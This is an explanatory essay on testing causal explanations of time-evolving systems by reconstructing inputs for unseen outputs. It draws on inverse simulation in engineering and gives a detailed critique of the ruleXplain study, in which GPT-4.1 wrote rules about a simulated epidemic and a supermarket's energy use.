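# Testing causal explanations by reconstructing the inputs behind unseen outputs

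## How the test works: from an output back to its inputs

A reconstruction test checks a causal explanation of a system whose behaviour unfolds over time. The tester takes an output that was not used to form the explanation, works out from the explanation which inputs should produce it, then feeds those inputs to the system, or to a computer model of it, and sees whether they produce that output.

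Engineers have long worked backward from outputs to inputs. *Inverse Simulation Methods and Applications* (Murray-Smith and Lu) traces the practice to the 1930s, when Jones studied the effect of gusts on an aircraft by inverting a simplified model of its motion. The method was later used mostly for helicopter flight, where an engineer specifies a manoeuvre and computes the control movements it requires. *The inverse simulation approach* (Murray-Smith, 2000) gives special attention to another use, checking a simulation model against the real machine. *Causality by Abstraction* (Biswas, Pedrielli and Candan, 2026) tries a version of the idea on rules that a language model wrote about a simulated epidemic.

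### Trajectories, delays and simulators

In an epidemic, for example, a health authority decides each week what share of people with symptoms to test and what share of people without symptoms. These two testing rates form the *input trajectory*, the values over time of the quantities that go into a system. The daily number of infections forms the *output trajectory*, the values over time of the quantity that the system produces. Over a hundred days, the input trajectory contains fifteen weekly values for each rate, thirty in all, and the output trajectory contains a hundred daily counts.

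A positive test has little effect on that day's infection count. If the person who tests positive stays at home and so does not infect two colleagues, the count is lower by two about a week later. An explanation of such a system therefore needs a *delay*, the time between a change in the input and the resulting change in the output. Comparing the testing and infection curves day by day would pair each infection count with the wrong testing rate. The delay is also why these explanations often link a trend in the input over one window of days to a *phase* of the output in a later window. A phase is a named stretch of the curve, such as growth, peak, decline or resurgence.

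Nobody can rerun last spring's epidemic with different testing rates, but a *simulator*, a program that computes an output trajectory from an input trajectory, can stand in for the real system. If $F$ is the system or its simulator, $u$ is an input trajectory and $y$ is the resulting output trajectory, then $y = F(u)$. Everything else that affects the output, such as how infectious the disease is and how many people carry it on the first day, is fixed inside $F$. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) treats simulators in general this way, from airflow equations to crowds of simulated agents. Even if a simulator contains every equation, its user may not know which feature of the input causes which feature of the output, and the paper lists explaining systems that evolve over time among the open challenges.

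### What a causal explanation claims

A causal explanation here is a claim about what the output would do if someone set the inputs to given values. Philosophers call this view a manipulability or interventionist theory of causation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses Judea Pearl's and Woodward's versions. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) holds that an explanation traces how an outcome depends on factors that one could in principle manipulate. An *intervention* changes the input and affects the output only through that input. Doubling the testing rate in districts chosen by lottery would qualify, but doubling it wherever hospitals are filling up would not, because whatever fills the hospitals also drives the infection count.

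Authorities usually follow the second policy, testing more when infections rise, so heavy testing and high counts go together in the records. A forecaster can reasonably predict one from the other, but a minister who mistook the correlation for a cause would cut testing to try to reduce infections.

An explanation may also agree with a *fitted output*, meaning an output trajectory used to form or refine it, without describing the system correctly. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with robot arms in *RoboColiseum*. A controller on each joint pushes the arm back toward its commanded position, so a simulated arm can track the recorded positions closely even when the model of its mechanics is poor. The paper therefore reports the error in torque, the turning force at each joint, separately from the error in position. In constant-speed sweeps, the position error was 0.336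 degrees for the second joint and 0.065 for the fourth, a fivefold difference, but the torque errors were nearly equal at 0.634 and 0.659 newton-metres. Judged by position alone, the fourth joint would have seemed much better modelled than the second.

### The test, step by step

The test needs a system $F$, an explanation, and a *target output* $y^*$, which is an output trajectory that nobody used to form the explanation.

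1. The tester derives from the explanation the set of input trajectories that would produce $y^*$ if the explanation were right. These are the *implied inputs*, $S(y^*)$.
2. A *generator*, which may be a person, a program or a language model, picks one concrete input trajectory $\hat{u}$ from $S(y^*)$.
3. The tester runs the system or simulator on $\hat{u}$ and obtains $F(\hat{u})$.
4. The tester computes the distance $d$ between $F(\hat{u})$ and $y^*$.
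5. The reconstruction succeeds if $d(F(\hat{u}), y^*) \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the tester fixed beforehand.

Suppose someone studies a spring in which infections rose early, fell, and rose again, and comes up with a short explanation. Infections grow when testing of people without symptoms stays low for some weeks, and they peak and decline when that testing jumps and stays high, both with a two-week delay. The target is a different season, with a quiet first month, growth from about day 35, a sharp peak near day 55, and no second rise. Working backward from the target, the person infers that testing must have been high for the first three weeks, low from about day 21 to day 41, and high from then to the end. The generator turns "high" and "low" into weekly percentages, and the simulator runs. The peak might arrive on day 57 at the right height, which a sensible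 tolerance would accept. Or infections might never take off, because three weeks of heavy testing left too few carriers to start a wave. In that case, the explanation is missing an important factor, the number of carriers who remain when testing drops.

The implied inputs form a set, often a large one. "Low" covers many percentages, and the invented explanation doesn't restrict the testing rate for people with symptoms. Systems also differ in how fully an output determines its input. Bradley and Thomson, in *Handling Qualities and Performance Aspects of the Simulation of Helicopters*, prescribe three components of velocity and one angle over time for a helicopter, and these four quantities uniquely determine its four controls. A single infection count doesn't uniquely determine two testing rates, since more of one kind of testing can make up for less of the other. The set can also be empty.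 An explanation with no rule for a second wave implies no inputs for a target that has one, so any input a generator produces for that target doesn't come from the explanation.

For the distance, Biswas and colleagues used the mean squared difference over the $T$ days of the trajectory:

$$d(y, y^*) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(y_t - y^*_t\right)^2$$

This is simple to compute but can give odd results. A sharp peak of the right height that comes too late to overlap with the real one scores worse than a flat line drawn at the average. Šćepanović and Döring (2021), in *Improving a real-time helicopter simulator model with linear input filters*, describe a related problem with the averaged error that helicopter engineers use. A score below 1 counts as good and one between 1 and 2 as adequate, but a constant velocity offset of one metre per second gives 3.28, even if the simulated aircraft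 follows every rise and fall perfectly. Certification authorities use tolerances instead. After a test input to the pitch control, the simulated pitch rate must stay within 10 per cent or 2 degrees per second of the recorded one, whichever is easier to meet, while motion about the other axes need only show the correct trend. An explanation in terms of phases probably needs similar tolerances for the timing and height of each phase.

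A tolerance also means little if it is finer than the simulator's own error. Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Generalizable Neural Operators for Inverse Problems*, inferred inputs for several physical systems and ran them through a learned approximation of each system. The approximation for scattered waves had a relative error of about 0.27. Six of the twelve inference methods they compared also scored about 0.27, so the score could hardly distinguish between those six.

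The tester also needs to fix the number of attempts in advance. A forward run of the simulator is usually quick, so a tester can try many candidate inputs and keep the best. With enough tries, this search can find a good input without any explanation. *Benchmarking deep inverse models over time, and the neural-adjoint method* (2020) makes explicit that the score depends on how many candidates one considers for each target, and that the best method with one try may fall behind when more are allowed.

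A reconstruction test also differs here from inverse simulation as engineers practise it. The most common inverse simulation algorithm guesses an input, runs the model forward, measures the error in the output and corrects the guess. When Murray-Smith and Lu feed the final input back into their ship model and the simulated ship makes the intended turn, they have checked the algorithm. The model could be wrong about real ships and still pass, because they use the same model for both the inversion and the check. In a reconstruction test, the inverse comes from the explanation and the check comes from $F$, so the test can reveal a disagreement between them. Once a tester uses a disagreement to amend the explanation, that target becomes a fitted output, and the next test needs a new target.

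### Forward prediction, the opposite test

In *forward prediction*, the tester picks an input trajectory, gives it to a predictor together with the explanation, and compares the predicted output with what the system does. Researchers who study explanations of machine-learning models often test in this direction and call it simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two forms. In forward simulation, the predictor sees an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor also sees an original input with its output, and must predict the effect of changing that input.

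Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues, in *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations*, ran such a test on rules about time series. A language model looked at a few example curves from each class that a classifier distinguishes and wrote rules in ordinary words, such as "sharp drop" or "slow recovery". A language model then had to predict the classifier's label for new curves. On two of four datasets, the rules raised accuracy from 70 to 97 per cent and from 38 to 92 per cent compared with showing the example curves alone. On the other two, they made no real difference. Twenty human participants did somewhat better with rules than without. On the harder of their two datasets, though, accuracy rose only from 0.770 to 0.793 while confidence rose from 2.7 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, so vague rules can make people more confident without making them much more accurate.

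The predictor in such a test may also know the answer already. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that language models used as predictors can bypass the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) addresses this by having the predictor answer once without the explanation and once with it, and counting only the improvement in the explanation's favour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested five predictor models and found no gain from the explanations that language models gave of their own behaviour. After the explaining models received extra training, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. These explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. A reconstruction test needs the same control, with the generator working once from the explanation and once without it.

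Forward prediction is better than reconstruction at catching a false exclusion, where an explanation wrongly rules out inputs that can produce the output. Suppose an explanation holds that infections decline only after heavy testing. When the target is a decline, the generator outputs heavy testing, infections fall, and the reconstruction succeeds. But infections may also fall under light testing once enough people are immune, and a forward test that starts from light testing will reveal this. Forward prediction is also better at catching an input that has no effect. If the explanation credits a decline to both testing rates when only one matters, a reconstruction that raises both will succeed, but a forward test that raises only the irrelevant one will show no decline.

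Reconstruction has an advantage over forward prediction when the interesting behaviour is rare. If only one input history in a thousand produces a late second wave, a tester who draws inputs at random will seldom see one, and an explanation can be quite wrong about late second waves and still predict well on average. A reconstruction test can start from a late second wave. It is also harder to pass by guessing than a forward test with only a few possible answers. A predictor who guesses between two classes is right half the time, while a generator has to supply thirty weekly rates that work together. A vague explanation such as "Infections will peak some time after testing falls" is a safe prediction about many epidemics, but it gives a generator almost no help in choosing those rates.

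Small errors also build up more in a forward test than in an inverse one. *System Identification For Constrained Robots* (2024) checks a model of a robot's leg both ways, on data not used to fit it. The inverse check compares the torque that the model implies with the measured torque. The forward check runs the model on the recorded torques without correction, and the simulated motion inevitably drifts away from the real one. Bradley and Thomson observe the same drift in helicopter simulations. A simulation that runs on a real pilot's recorded control movements can enter kinds of flight that the real aircraft never did, whereas an inverse simulation stays on the flight path by construction. A nearly correct model can therefore fail a long forward test. An inverse test measures error more locally. According to Šćepanović and Döring, the difference between the pilot's controls and those that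 inverse simulation yields reflects both the model's deficiencies and outside disturbances. A reconstruction test keeps only part of this benefit, since it ends with a forward run, which can also drift in an unstable system.

### Three results of rising strength

A report that "the reconstruction worked" can mean three things.

The weakest result is *single reproduction*, in which the one input that the generator picked gives the target output, within tolerance. This establishes that the explanation allows at least one input that works. Machine-learning researchers call the remaining distance between the reproduced output and the target the re-simulation error.

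*Full-set reproduction* is a much stronger test. Every input that the explanation allows must give the target output to within $\varepsilon$, so $d(F(u), y^*) \le \varepsilon$ for all $u$ in $S(y^*)$. This is much closer to the claim in a causal explanation. If heavy testing for three weeks brings infections down, it should do so at every rate that counts as heavy, whatever the authority does about the other testing rate, unless the explanation includes a further condition. A tester can't run every member of a large set, but can sample from it or search it for the member whose output is furthest from the target. Keeping the best of many tries tests only whether some allowed input works.

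*Benchmarking Invertible Architectures on Inverse Problems* (2021) gives an example of a check on the whole set. The task is to find joint positions that put the tip of a robot arm at a given point, and many positions work. For 1,000 unseen targets, the study measures the re-simulation error and, separately, how far the whole spread of proposed positions differs from a reference spread. To build the reference, it draws positions at random and keeps those that reach the target. The second measure also penalises a method for leaving out positions that work. Full-set reproduction does not, so an explanation can pass it by naming only inputs that succeed, even if it leaves out half of the inputs that would.

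*Recovery* means that the reconstructed input matches the one that really occurred. Checking this takes a record of the true input, which a tester always has if the target came from a simulator run. *Optimization Landscapes Learned* (2025) computes both the error between the predicted and true inputs and the error between the outputs they produce. The output error can be tiny even when the input error is large. For example, Murray-Smith and Lu calculated the input for one manoeuvre three times, changing only the length of the time step. All three inputs produced the required trajectory, but two were well behaved and the third carried slowly growing oscillations.

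Failure to recover the true input counts much more heavily against an explanation when the output determines that input. Otherwise, even a sound explanation cannot recover it from the output. Thorpe and colleagues worked with Burgers' equation, which describes waves that steepen into shocks and spread out, and under which many different starting conditions lead to nearly identical outputs. Several of their methods returned something close to the average of the possible inputs, which reproduced the output well but showed none of the variety among those inputs. They consider it not meaningful to compare a predicted input with the true one where solutions are not unique. Even a successful recovery is limited evidence, because it tests only one of the inputs that the explanation implies.

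### The argument from success to a sound explanation

Call an explanation *sound* if its claims about what the output would do under given inputs are true over the range of behaviour it covers. A successful reconstruction is evidence of soundness only in company with some premises, and the argument runs like this:

1. The target output played no part in forming or refining the explanation.
2. The target is *reachable*: at least one permitted input trajectory can produce it. (A success settles this by itself, to within the tolerance, but a failure does not.)
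3. The inputs affect the output, enough that some permitted inputs would have missed the target by more than the tolerance.
4. The explanation, and not the generator's own knowledge or luck, fixes the input that the tester tries.
5. The simulator is faithful: where it stands in for a real system, it responds to the inputs as that system would.
6. The input reproduced the target output within the tolerance.
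7. So the success is evidence that the explanation is sound for behaviour of the kind that the target shows.

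## Rules written by a language model, tested on unseen epidemic curves

In ruleXplain, a method by Biswas and colleagues, a language model reads several input trajectories that lead to nearly the same output, then writes a short list of rules, each linking a trend in the inputs to a phase of the output. The researchers gave the model two epidemic curves not used to make the rules and asked it for testing rates that would produce them. In the simulator, those rates gave curves that followed both targets with what the researchers call "reasonable accuracy", while a deliberately falsified set of rules did clearly worse. This is good evidence that the model used the rules, but weaker evidence that the rules describe the epidemic correctly, mainly because of how the rules and the two targets were made.

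### Two simulators

The epidemic simulator PySIRTEM sorts a population into groups, such as susceptible people and infected people with or without symptoms, and moves people between them at set rates. *PySIRTEM* (Biswas, Pedrielli and Candan, 2025) describes 46 such groups, with delays for the course of the illness and for test results. For ruleXplain, the researchers varied only the two weekly testing rates.

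The daily infection count gives people without symptoms less weight, in proportion to how infectious they are, and leaves out people whose infections were correctly identified by testing. More testing should therefore lower the count, both by removing people from it and by preventing later infections. The fitted output covers 22 March to 30 June 2020 and uses records from the COVID Tracking Project, which collected US test results.

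PySIRTEM can match such records well. For Arizona, the 2025 paper reports an average normalised error of 175, against 2,226 for the older version of the simulator. But PySIRTEM re-estimates three of its rates every week from the same records, so a close match doesn't prove that it responds to a change in testing as a real epidemic would. The ruleXplain experiments test only explanations of the simulator.

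EnergyPlus, the other simulator, computes a building's energy use. Its inputs here are hourly outdoor temperature and sunlight strength, and its output is a supermarket's electricity use over 100 hours in early January 1997. The paper's main text places the supermarket in Miami, but the appendix names a weather file from Dulles airport, near Washington. The location affects how the rules should be interpreted, because warmer January weather could raise demand for cooling in Miami but lower demand for heating near Washington.

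### Twenty inputs for one output

Very different causes can produce almost the same epidemic curve. *A comparative study of simulation-based inference methods for epidemic models* (Jang, Candan and Chowell, 2026) gives an example from a textbook model with only four groups of people. If the starting numbers are unknown, different combinations of infection rate and population size produce indistinguishable curves, and running more simulations doesn't separate them. ruleXplain makes use of this ambiguity by first collecting twenty different inputs whose outputs are all close to the fitted one.

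It looks for them one at a time. To find input number $p$, it solves

$$\min_{u^{p}}\; d\left(F(u^{p}),\,y^{\text{fit}}\right)-\lambda\,D(u^{p})$$

where $y^{\text{fit}}$ is the fitted output, $d$ is the mean squared difference, and every input value must stay within set limits. $D$ measures how much the new input differs from the $p-1$ inputs already found:

$$D(u^{p})=\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{p-1}\;\sum_{j=1}^{J}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\frac{u^{p}_{j,t}-u^{\ell}_{j,t}}{u^{\ell}_{j,t}}\right|$$

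Here $u^{p}_{j,t}$ is the value of input $j$ at time $t$, and $J$ is the number of inputs (two for both simulators). Because the search subtracts $D$, it favours inputs unlike the earlier ones. The user chooses the weight $\lambda$, which sets how much misfit is allowed in exchange for variety. The first input has no earlier ones to differ from, so it is scored on misfit alone. The researchers ran the search with the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, an algorithm that tries more values like those that have scored well.

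This measure of variety expresses each difference as a share of the earlier value, so moving a testing rate from 1 to 2 per cent adds as much variety as moving it from 20 to 40 per cent, though the larger change affects twenty times as many people. The search can therefore score well by changing very low rates that hardly affect the curve. The measure also averages over all the earlier inputs, so a near copy of one of them can still score well if it is far from the rest.

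Next, an algorithm called UMAP places the inputs as points on a plane, with similar inputs close together, and another called K-means groups the points into clusters. The language model receives one representative input from each cluster. Biswas and colleagues argue that this preserves the variety of the inputs while preventing a large cluster of similar ones from dominating the rules.

The bigger difficulty is that every example leads to the same curve. The examples show what the successful inputs have in common, but not what happens when that common feature is absent. Suppose that in every example, testing of people without symptoms is high around day 60, and infections rise again around day 75. The high testing may have caused the rise, had no effect on it, or even dampened it. To find out, one needs an input with low testing around day 60 and the output it produces. The examples contain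 no contrasting outputs, so the language model gets one only if a later failed attempt happens to provide it.

### From examples to rules

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and hid the subject from it, presenting the inputs and outputs as abstract series of numbers so that it would have to rely on the examples rather than prior knowledge of epidemics or buildings. They did tell it in the prompt whether the output moves in the same direction as the inputs or the opposite one, and that effects may be delayed. They also limited it to seven labels for input trends, such as "slow rise" and "sharp spike", and five for output phases: initial growth, peak formation, post-peak, decline and resurgence.

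Each rule has the form of a logical formula. The fifth epidemic rule is

$$\square_{[56,70]}\left(\text{SlowRise}(X_s)\wedge\text{HighStable}(X_a)\right)\rightarrow\lozenge_{[71,85]}\,\text{Resurgence}(Y)$$

where $X_s$ and $X_a$ are the testing rates for people with and without symptoms, and $Y$ is the infection count. The square means "throughout these days" and the diamond means "at some time in these days". Read aloud, the rule is: if testing of people with symptoms rises slowly from day 56 to day 70, and testing of people without symptoms stays high over the same days, then infections will start to rise again at some time between day 71 and day 85.

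The table gives all six epidemic rules, along with the falsified versions that the researchers used in their last experiment. In each pair of trends, the first is for people with symptoms and the second for people without.

| Input days | Output days and phase | Extracted rule | Falsified rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 15–29, initial growth | low; slow rise | sharp spike; low |
| 14–28 | 29–43, peak formation | moderate; slow rise | high and stable; high and stable |
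| 28–42 | 43–57, post-peak | sharp spike; low | low; dip then rise |
| 42–56 | 57–71, decline | dip then rise; low | sharp spike; high and stable |
| 56–70 | 71–85, resurgence | slow rise; high and stable | moderate; low |
| 70–100 | 85–100, peak formation | moderate; slow rise | high and stable; high and stable |

The rules give no numbers for words such as "low" or for the height of a peak. A two-week window has only two weekly values of each rate, so a "dip then rise" has to fit into two numbers. Much of a reconstruction's accuracy must therefore come from the numbers the model chooses or from the simulator.

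The resurgence rule is also surprising as a causal claim, because it implies that heavy testing leads to more infections. In an experiment in Biswas and colleagues' 2025 paper, the testing rate began to rise halfway through a simulated epidemic. The number of infected people then gradually fell, and the peak was later and lower than it would otherwise have been. The comparison isn't exact, because that experiment used a steadily rising infection rate. Still, the rule may only describe the testing that came before a resurgence with some other cause.

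The rules also have timing problems. The rule language allows a delay condition, which requires the output window to open after the input window closes. The first five epidemic rules meet this condition by one day. The sixth does not, because its input window covers days 70 to 100 and its output window covers days 85 to 100, so testing on day 99 could help explain a peak on day 90.

All thirteen EnergyPlus rules break the condition. In the first, low temperature and low sunlight in hours 0 to 9 lead to declining electricity use in hours 0 to 8. The output windows probably include their last hour while the input windows leave it out. If so, the two windows are identical and the rule has no delay. A supermarket's electricity use may well respond within the hour, but in that case EnergyPlus is a poor test of a method designed for delayed effects. GPT-4.1 may also have picked up the pattern from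 its prompt, where one of the sample rules links inputs on days 0 to 15 with a peak on days 0 to 20.

The thirteen rules contain only five different pairings of input trends and output phases. Five of the rules pair low temperature and low sunlight with declining electricity use, a pattern that could describe nightfall.

### The refinement loop

GPT-4.1 revises its first set of rules in a loop. It receives the rules and the examples, and writes a new input trajectory that follows the rules but differs from every example. To do this, it has to divide the fitted curve into phases, find the rule for each phase, and justify the numbers it chooses. The researchers run this input through the simulator and show GPT-4.1 the resulting curve. GPT-4.1 compares it with the fitted curve and rewrites the rules it identifies as faulty. The loop ends when the mean squared difference between the curves falls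 below a tolerance, or after a maximum number of rounds.

A mismatch doesn't show whether the rule or the numbers were wrong. Suppose "low" testing is set to 3 per cent and the peak comes out too small. The same rule might have given the right peak at 1 per cent. The model may then rewrite a sound rule to make up for a poor choice of numbers.

The loop also depends on people. When the researchers noticed a difference between the new curve and the fitted one, they added a constraint in words, for example that the new curve had a weaker resurgence or that the inputs should not oscillate. They introduced these constraints gradually to avoid overloading the model, and they leave automating this step to future work. People who knew what the curves represented therefore helped shape the final rules, and it is unclear how good the rules would have been without their help.

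### Reconstructing the fitted output

The first experiment checked whether the final rules could reproduce the curves used to make them. On both simulators, the reconstructed output closely matched the fitted output in timing and size, and the error fell over successive rounds. This shows that the loop converged, but it is little evidence for the rules, because the loop revises them until the error is small enough or the rounds run out.

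The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 for inputs that would produce the fitted output, giving it neither rules nor examples, rules alone, or both. The outputs were least accurate with neither, and rules alone improved them greatly. Adding examples helped slightly with the epidemic but made the supermarket result follow the fitted curve less flexibly, which Biswas and colleagues interpret as possible overfitting to the examples.

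The improvement with rules is encouraging, but the prompts differed in other ways too. The prompt without rules gives the model only the target curve, the permitted ranges and the fact that the inputs affect the output. The paper's printed prompt for generating inputs from rules also gives the direction of the effect, mentions delays, and has the model work through the curve phase by phase. Any of these could improve the answer. The comparison also lacks a condition with examples but no rules. The examples are inputs that already work, so the model might have done just as well by slightly altering one of them.

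Under all three conditions, even without rules, the main phases came at the right time. Biswas and colleagues suspect that this is because they held fixed the infection rate, the main driver of the simulated epidemic. If they are right, the correct timing of the peak is not evidence for the rules. This is a problem because most of what the rules specify about the output is its timing. The improvement with the rules must have been mainly in the size of the phases, which the rules affect only through loose words for the inputs, such as "low" and "moderate".

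### Two unseen targets

Biswas and colleagues used PySIRTEM to make two new curves for the generalisation test. Both begin with a long period of few infections. The *late-peak target* then has a sharp peak and no resurgence. The *late-resurgence target* has mild growth, a slight dip, and a high resurgence near the end. They chose the late-peak target because its phases are easy to match to the rules, and the late-resurgence target because its phases are not. Ease of matching does not show how far either target differs from the fitted curve. They left out EnergyPlus for lack of space.

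GPT-4.1 received the six rules without the examples. The inputs it wrote produced curves that followed both targets with the "reasonable accuracy" mentioned earlier. With the falsified rules, the curves were much further off in timing and size. The researchers present these results as plots, without error figures or a threshold for success. They also don't report how many inputs the model wrote for each target or how much the results varied. A language model can give a different answer each time, so a single good curve may not be typical.

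One strength of the test is that the rules came from a different curve and GPT-4.1 had no successful inputs to copy. Another is the comparison with falsified rules, which suggests that the model's choice of inputs depended on the rules. If GPT-4.1 had ignored the rules and relied on its own guess, falsifying them should have made little difference.

The comparison doesn't establish that the real rules helped, however, because the researchers did not test the new targets without any rules. Suppose the error is 10 with falsified rules and 4 with real ones. If the error without rules would also be 4, the real rules contributed nothing and the falsified ones did harm. If it would be 9, the real rules account for most of the difference. The researchers already had a prompt without rules from their earlier comparison.

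Biswas and colleagues describe the falsification as inverting and replacing a subset of the relationships, but all twelve input trends in the table differ from the originals. A model that follows instructions this different will probably produce a very different curve, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a smaller error in the rules would be noticeable. The falsified rules may also have come with example inputs, which the real rules did not. According to the appendix, the researchers put the falsified rules into the same prompt as in the refinement loop, which has a place for examples. Any examples there could also have misled the model, since they belong to a different curve.

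Two of the falsified rules are arguably closer to how testing works in PySIRTEM than the rules they replaced. One says that heavy testing of both groups leads to a decline, and the other says that low testing of people without symptoms leads to a resurgence. It is unlikely that these two did worse because they reversed cause and effect. The reason may be the other four rules or the numbers the model chose.

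### Infection rates and calendar dates

To make the new targets, the researchers varied the infection rate as well as the testing rates. Jang and colleagues define the infection rate as the number of new infections one infectious person causes per day. The rules don't include it, although it has a large effect on the curve. When Biswas and colleagues fitted PySIRTEM to the Arizona records in 2025, rises in positive cases followed peaks in the infection rate.

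The paper doesn't specify which infection rate the simulator used when it ran the model's inputs, and how much the reconstruction proves depends on that rate. It may have been the rate that had produced the target. If so, much of the answer was already in the simulator, and the peak might have come at about the right time under many different testing rates, as it did for the fitted curve.

Alternatively, they may have kept the original infection rate. The testing rates would then have had to make up for the difference, so a close match would be more impressive. But the target would have come from a system with different settings and might not be reachable, so a poor match would not necessarily count against the rules.

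The effect of testing in PySIRTEM also depends on the infection rate. In the 2025 experiments, a high testing rate quickly flattened the curve of reported cases when the infection rate was falling fast. When the infection rate rose to a peak and then fell, concentrating testing in a single peak was mostly ineffective. Rules extracted under one infection rate might therefore fail under another, even if they were correct for the original epidemic.

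The dates in the rules cause a further problem. Initial growth belongs to days 15 to 29 and the first peak to days 29 to 43, but both targets stay low for a long time at the start. Taken literally, the rules don't specify which inputs would produce the same phases on other dates. To use them, GPT-4.1 had to treat each one as a pattern that could begin on any day $\tau$. The first rule then becomes

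$$\square_{[\tau,\tau+14]}\left(\text{Low}(X_s)\wedge\text{SlowRise}(X_a)\right)\rightarrow\lozenge_{[\tau+15,\tau+29]}\,\text{InitialGrowth}(Y)$$

for every $\tau$. This is a much stronger claim than the rule in the table. It implies that the same testing pattern has the same effect early and late in an epidemic, when the numbers of infected and immune people may be very different. The prompt encourages this reading by having the model look up the rule for each phase of the target. A successful reconstruction would therefore support a more general set of rules than the one the researchers published, with shifts in timing that the model chose for itself.

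Even these shifted rules don't cover the first two weeks of output, and none of the five phases describes a long quiet period. The model had to choose the early testing rates with little or no guidance.

The same concern applies to most of the late-resurgence target. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that its phases can't be mapped directly to the rules, and the less the rules determine the inputs, the less a good match supports the rules. Although the late-resurgence target looks like the harder test, the late-peak target is the better test of the rules because they determine more of its inputs.

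### Stated limits and later work

Biswas and colleagues acknowledge two limits. They did not compare the rules with the simulator's equations, because their goal was to write valid, reusable explanations in a restricted language, not to recover the simulator's true mechanism. They also did not compare ruleXplain with other rule-learning methods or with methods such as symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. They say this is because they want to explain delayed causes, not to predict or classify.

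These are fair descriptions of their aims, but stricter tests were possible without changing them. Since the simulator can run any permitted input, the researchers could have checked the resurgence rule directly by raising and lowering the testing rates between days 56 and 70 and comparing later infections. They could also have put rules from another method through the same reconstruction test. And they could have used the search that found the original twenty inputs to look for inputs for the new targets. That would have indicated how closely any testing rates could match those targets, and so how good "reasonable accuracy" was.

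Biswas and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 19 February 2026 and do not seem to have revised it since. The paper links to its code, but no public repository is easy to find under the method's name. No one appears to have repeated the experiments with the same model or a newer one. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and a stronger one might gain more from the rules by applying them more skilfully, or it might work out suitable testing rates so well without them that the rules made no difference.

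## What counts as a qualitatively different output

Biswas and colleagues describe their unseen targets as having "distinct qualitative dynamics". Whether they are right depends on what "qualitative" means, because an output can be new in the everyday sense but not in the mathematical sense, or the reverse. In the everyday sense, an output is qualitatively different if it has different phases or has them in a different order. In the mathematical sense, it is qualitatively different if the system would settle into a different kind of behaviour, such as rest, a repeating cycle or chaos, if it ran for ever.

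### A different sequence of phases

A tester can make the everyday sense exact by splitting each curve into phases and listing their names in order, ignoring dates and heights. Two outputs are qualitatively different if their lists differ. The ruleXplain rules split the fitted epidemic curve into initial growth, peak formation, post-peak, decline, resurgence, and peak formation, in that order. Another curve with the same list is not qualitatively different, even if its peaks are half as high and come a month later.

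Whether two outputs count as qualitatively different depends on the classes used to describe them. *Structure-oriented Behavior Tests in Model Validation* (Barlas and Kanar, 2000) sorts curves into six classes: constant, growth, decline, growth then decline, decline then growth, and oscillation. An epidemic with one wave belongs under growth then decline. Epidemics with two and three waves probably both belong under oscillation, although listing the phases of each curve would distinguish them. Within the classes, Barlas and Kanar separate decay to zero from decay to a higher level. The two curves can look nearly the same, but in a population model only decay to zero means extinction.

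The tester also has to decide how deep a dip must be to count as a decline. Barlas and Kanar wrote a program that cuts a curve into equal segments, measures the slope, curvature and average level of each, and assigns the curve to the class whose training examples it most resembles. A fixed procedure like this keeps the tester from counting a small dip as a decline only when it suits the explanation.

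System dynamics models companies, economies and populations as networks of feedback. In 1980, Jay Forrester and Peter Senge proposed 17 tests for such models. *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* (Zagonel and Corbet) lists them under structure, behaviour and policy. *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models* (Sterman, 1983) restates the tests as questions, two of which concern new behaviour. The family-member test checks whether a model of a city can reproduce New York, Dallas, Carson City and Calcutta when given each city's parameters. The surprise-behaviour test checks whether the model points to a kind of behaviour that nobody had recognised in the real system. A reconstruction test with an unfamiliar target is less open-ended, because the tester chooses the behaviour beforehand.

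Barlas (1994), in *Model Validation in System Dynamics*, adds that the right comparison depends on the type of curve. For a steady oscillation, a tester can use standard statistics to compare trends, periods, averages, variation and time lags. For a passing event, such as a single boom and bust, Barlas considers standard statistics practically impossible to apply and recommends comparing visible features, such as the height of a peak, the time between two peaks and the number of inflection points (where the curve switches between bending up and bending down). A hundred-day epidemic is a passing event, so these features are a better basis for judging its reconstruction.

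Because a model can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reasons, Barlas would test its structure first. One way is to predict that the real system would show behaviour $B$ under some condition $C$, usually an extreme one, and then run the model under $C$. For example, if the birth rate falls to zero, food consumption should gradually fall to zero too. In a 1996 article, Barlas called tests of this type the most promising direction for research on validation. A reconstruction test instead starts from $B$ and looks for a $C$ that produces it.

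### A different kind of long-run behaviour

The mathematical sense starts from the *state* of a system, the set of numbers that determines what it does next. For a ball rolling along a track, these are its position and velocity. The *state space* is the set of all possible states.

Suppose the track has two dips with a hump between them, and friction slows the ball. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, use a system of this kind, the Duffing system:

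$$\dot{x}=y,\qquad \dot{y}=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,y-bx-\tfrac{1}{10}\,x^3,\qquad b=-1$$

Here $x$ is the position, $y$ is the velocity, and a dot means the rate of change. From almost every starting state, the ball comes to rest in one of the dips, at $x=-3.16$ or $x=3.16$. Each of these resting states is an *attractor*, a behaviour that the system settles into, and the starting states that lead to it form its *basin*. Attractors can also be repeating cycles or chaotic motions, and one system can have attractors of different kinds. Göring and colleagues give the example of a model neuron that either stays at rest or keeps firing, depending on its starting state.

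A *bifurcation* is a change in the kind of behaviour as a parameter crosses a critical value. As $b$ rises from $-1$ towards zero, the dips move closer together and the hump shrinks. At $b=0$ the dips merge, and for $b \ge 0$ the ball always comes to rest in the middle.

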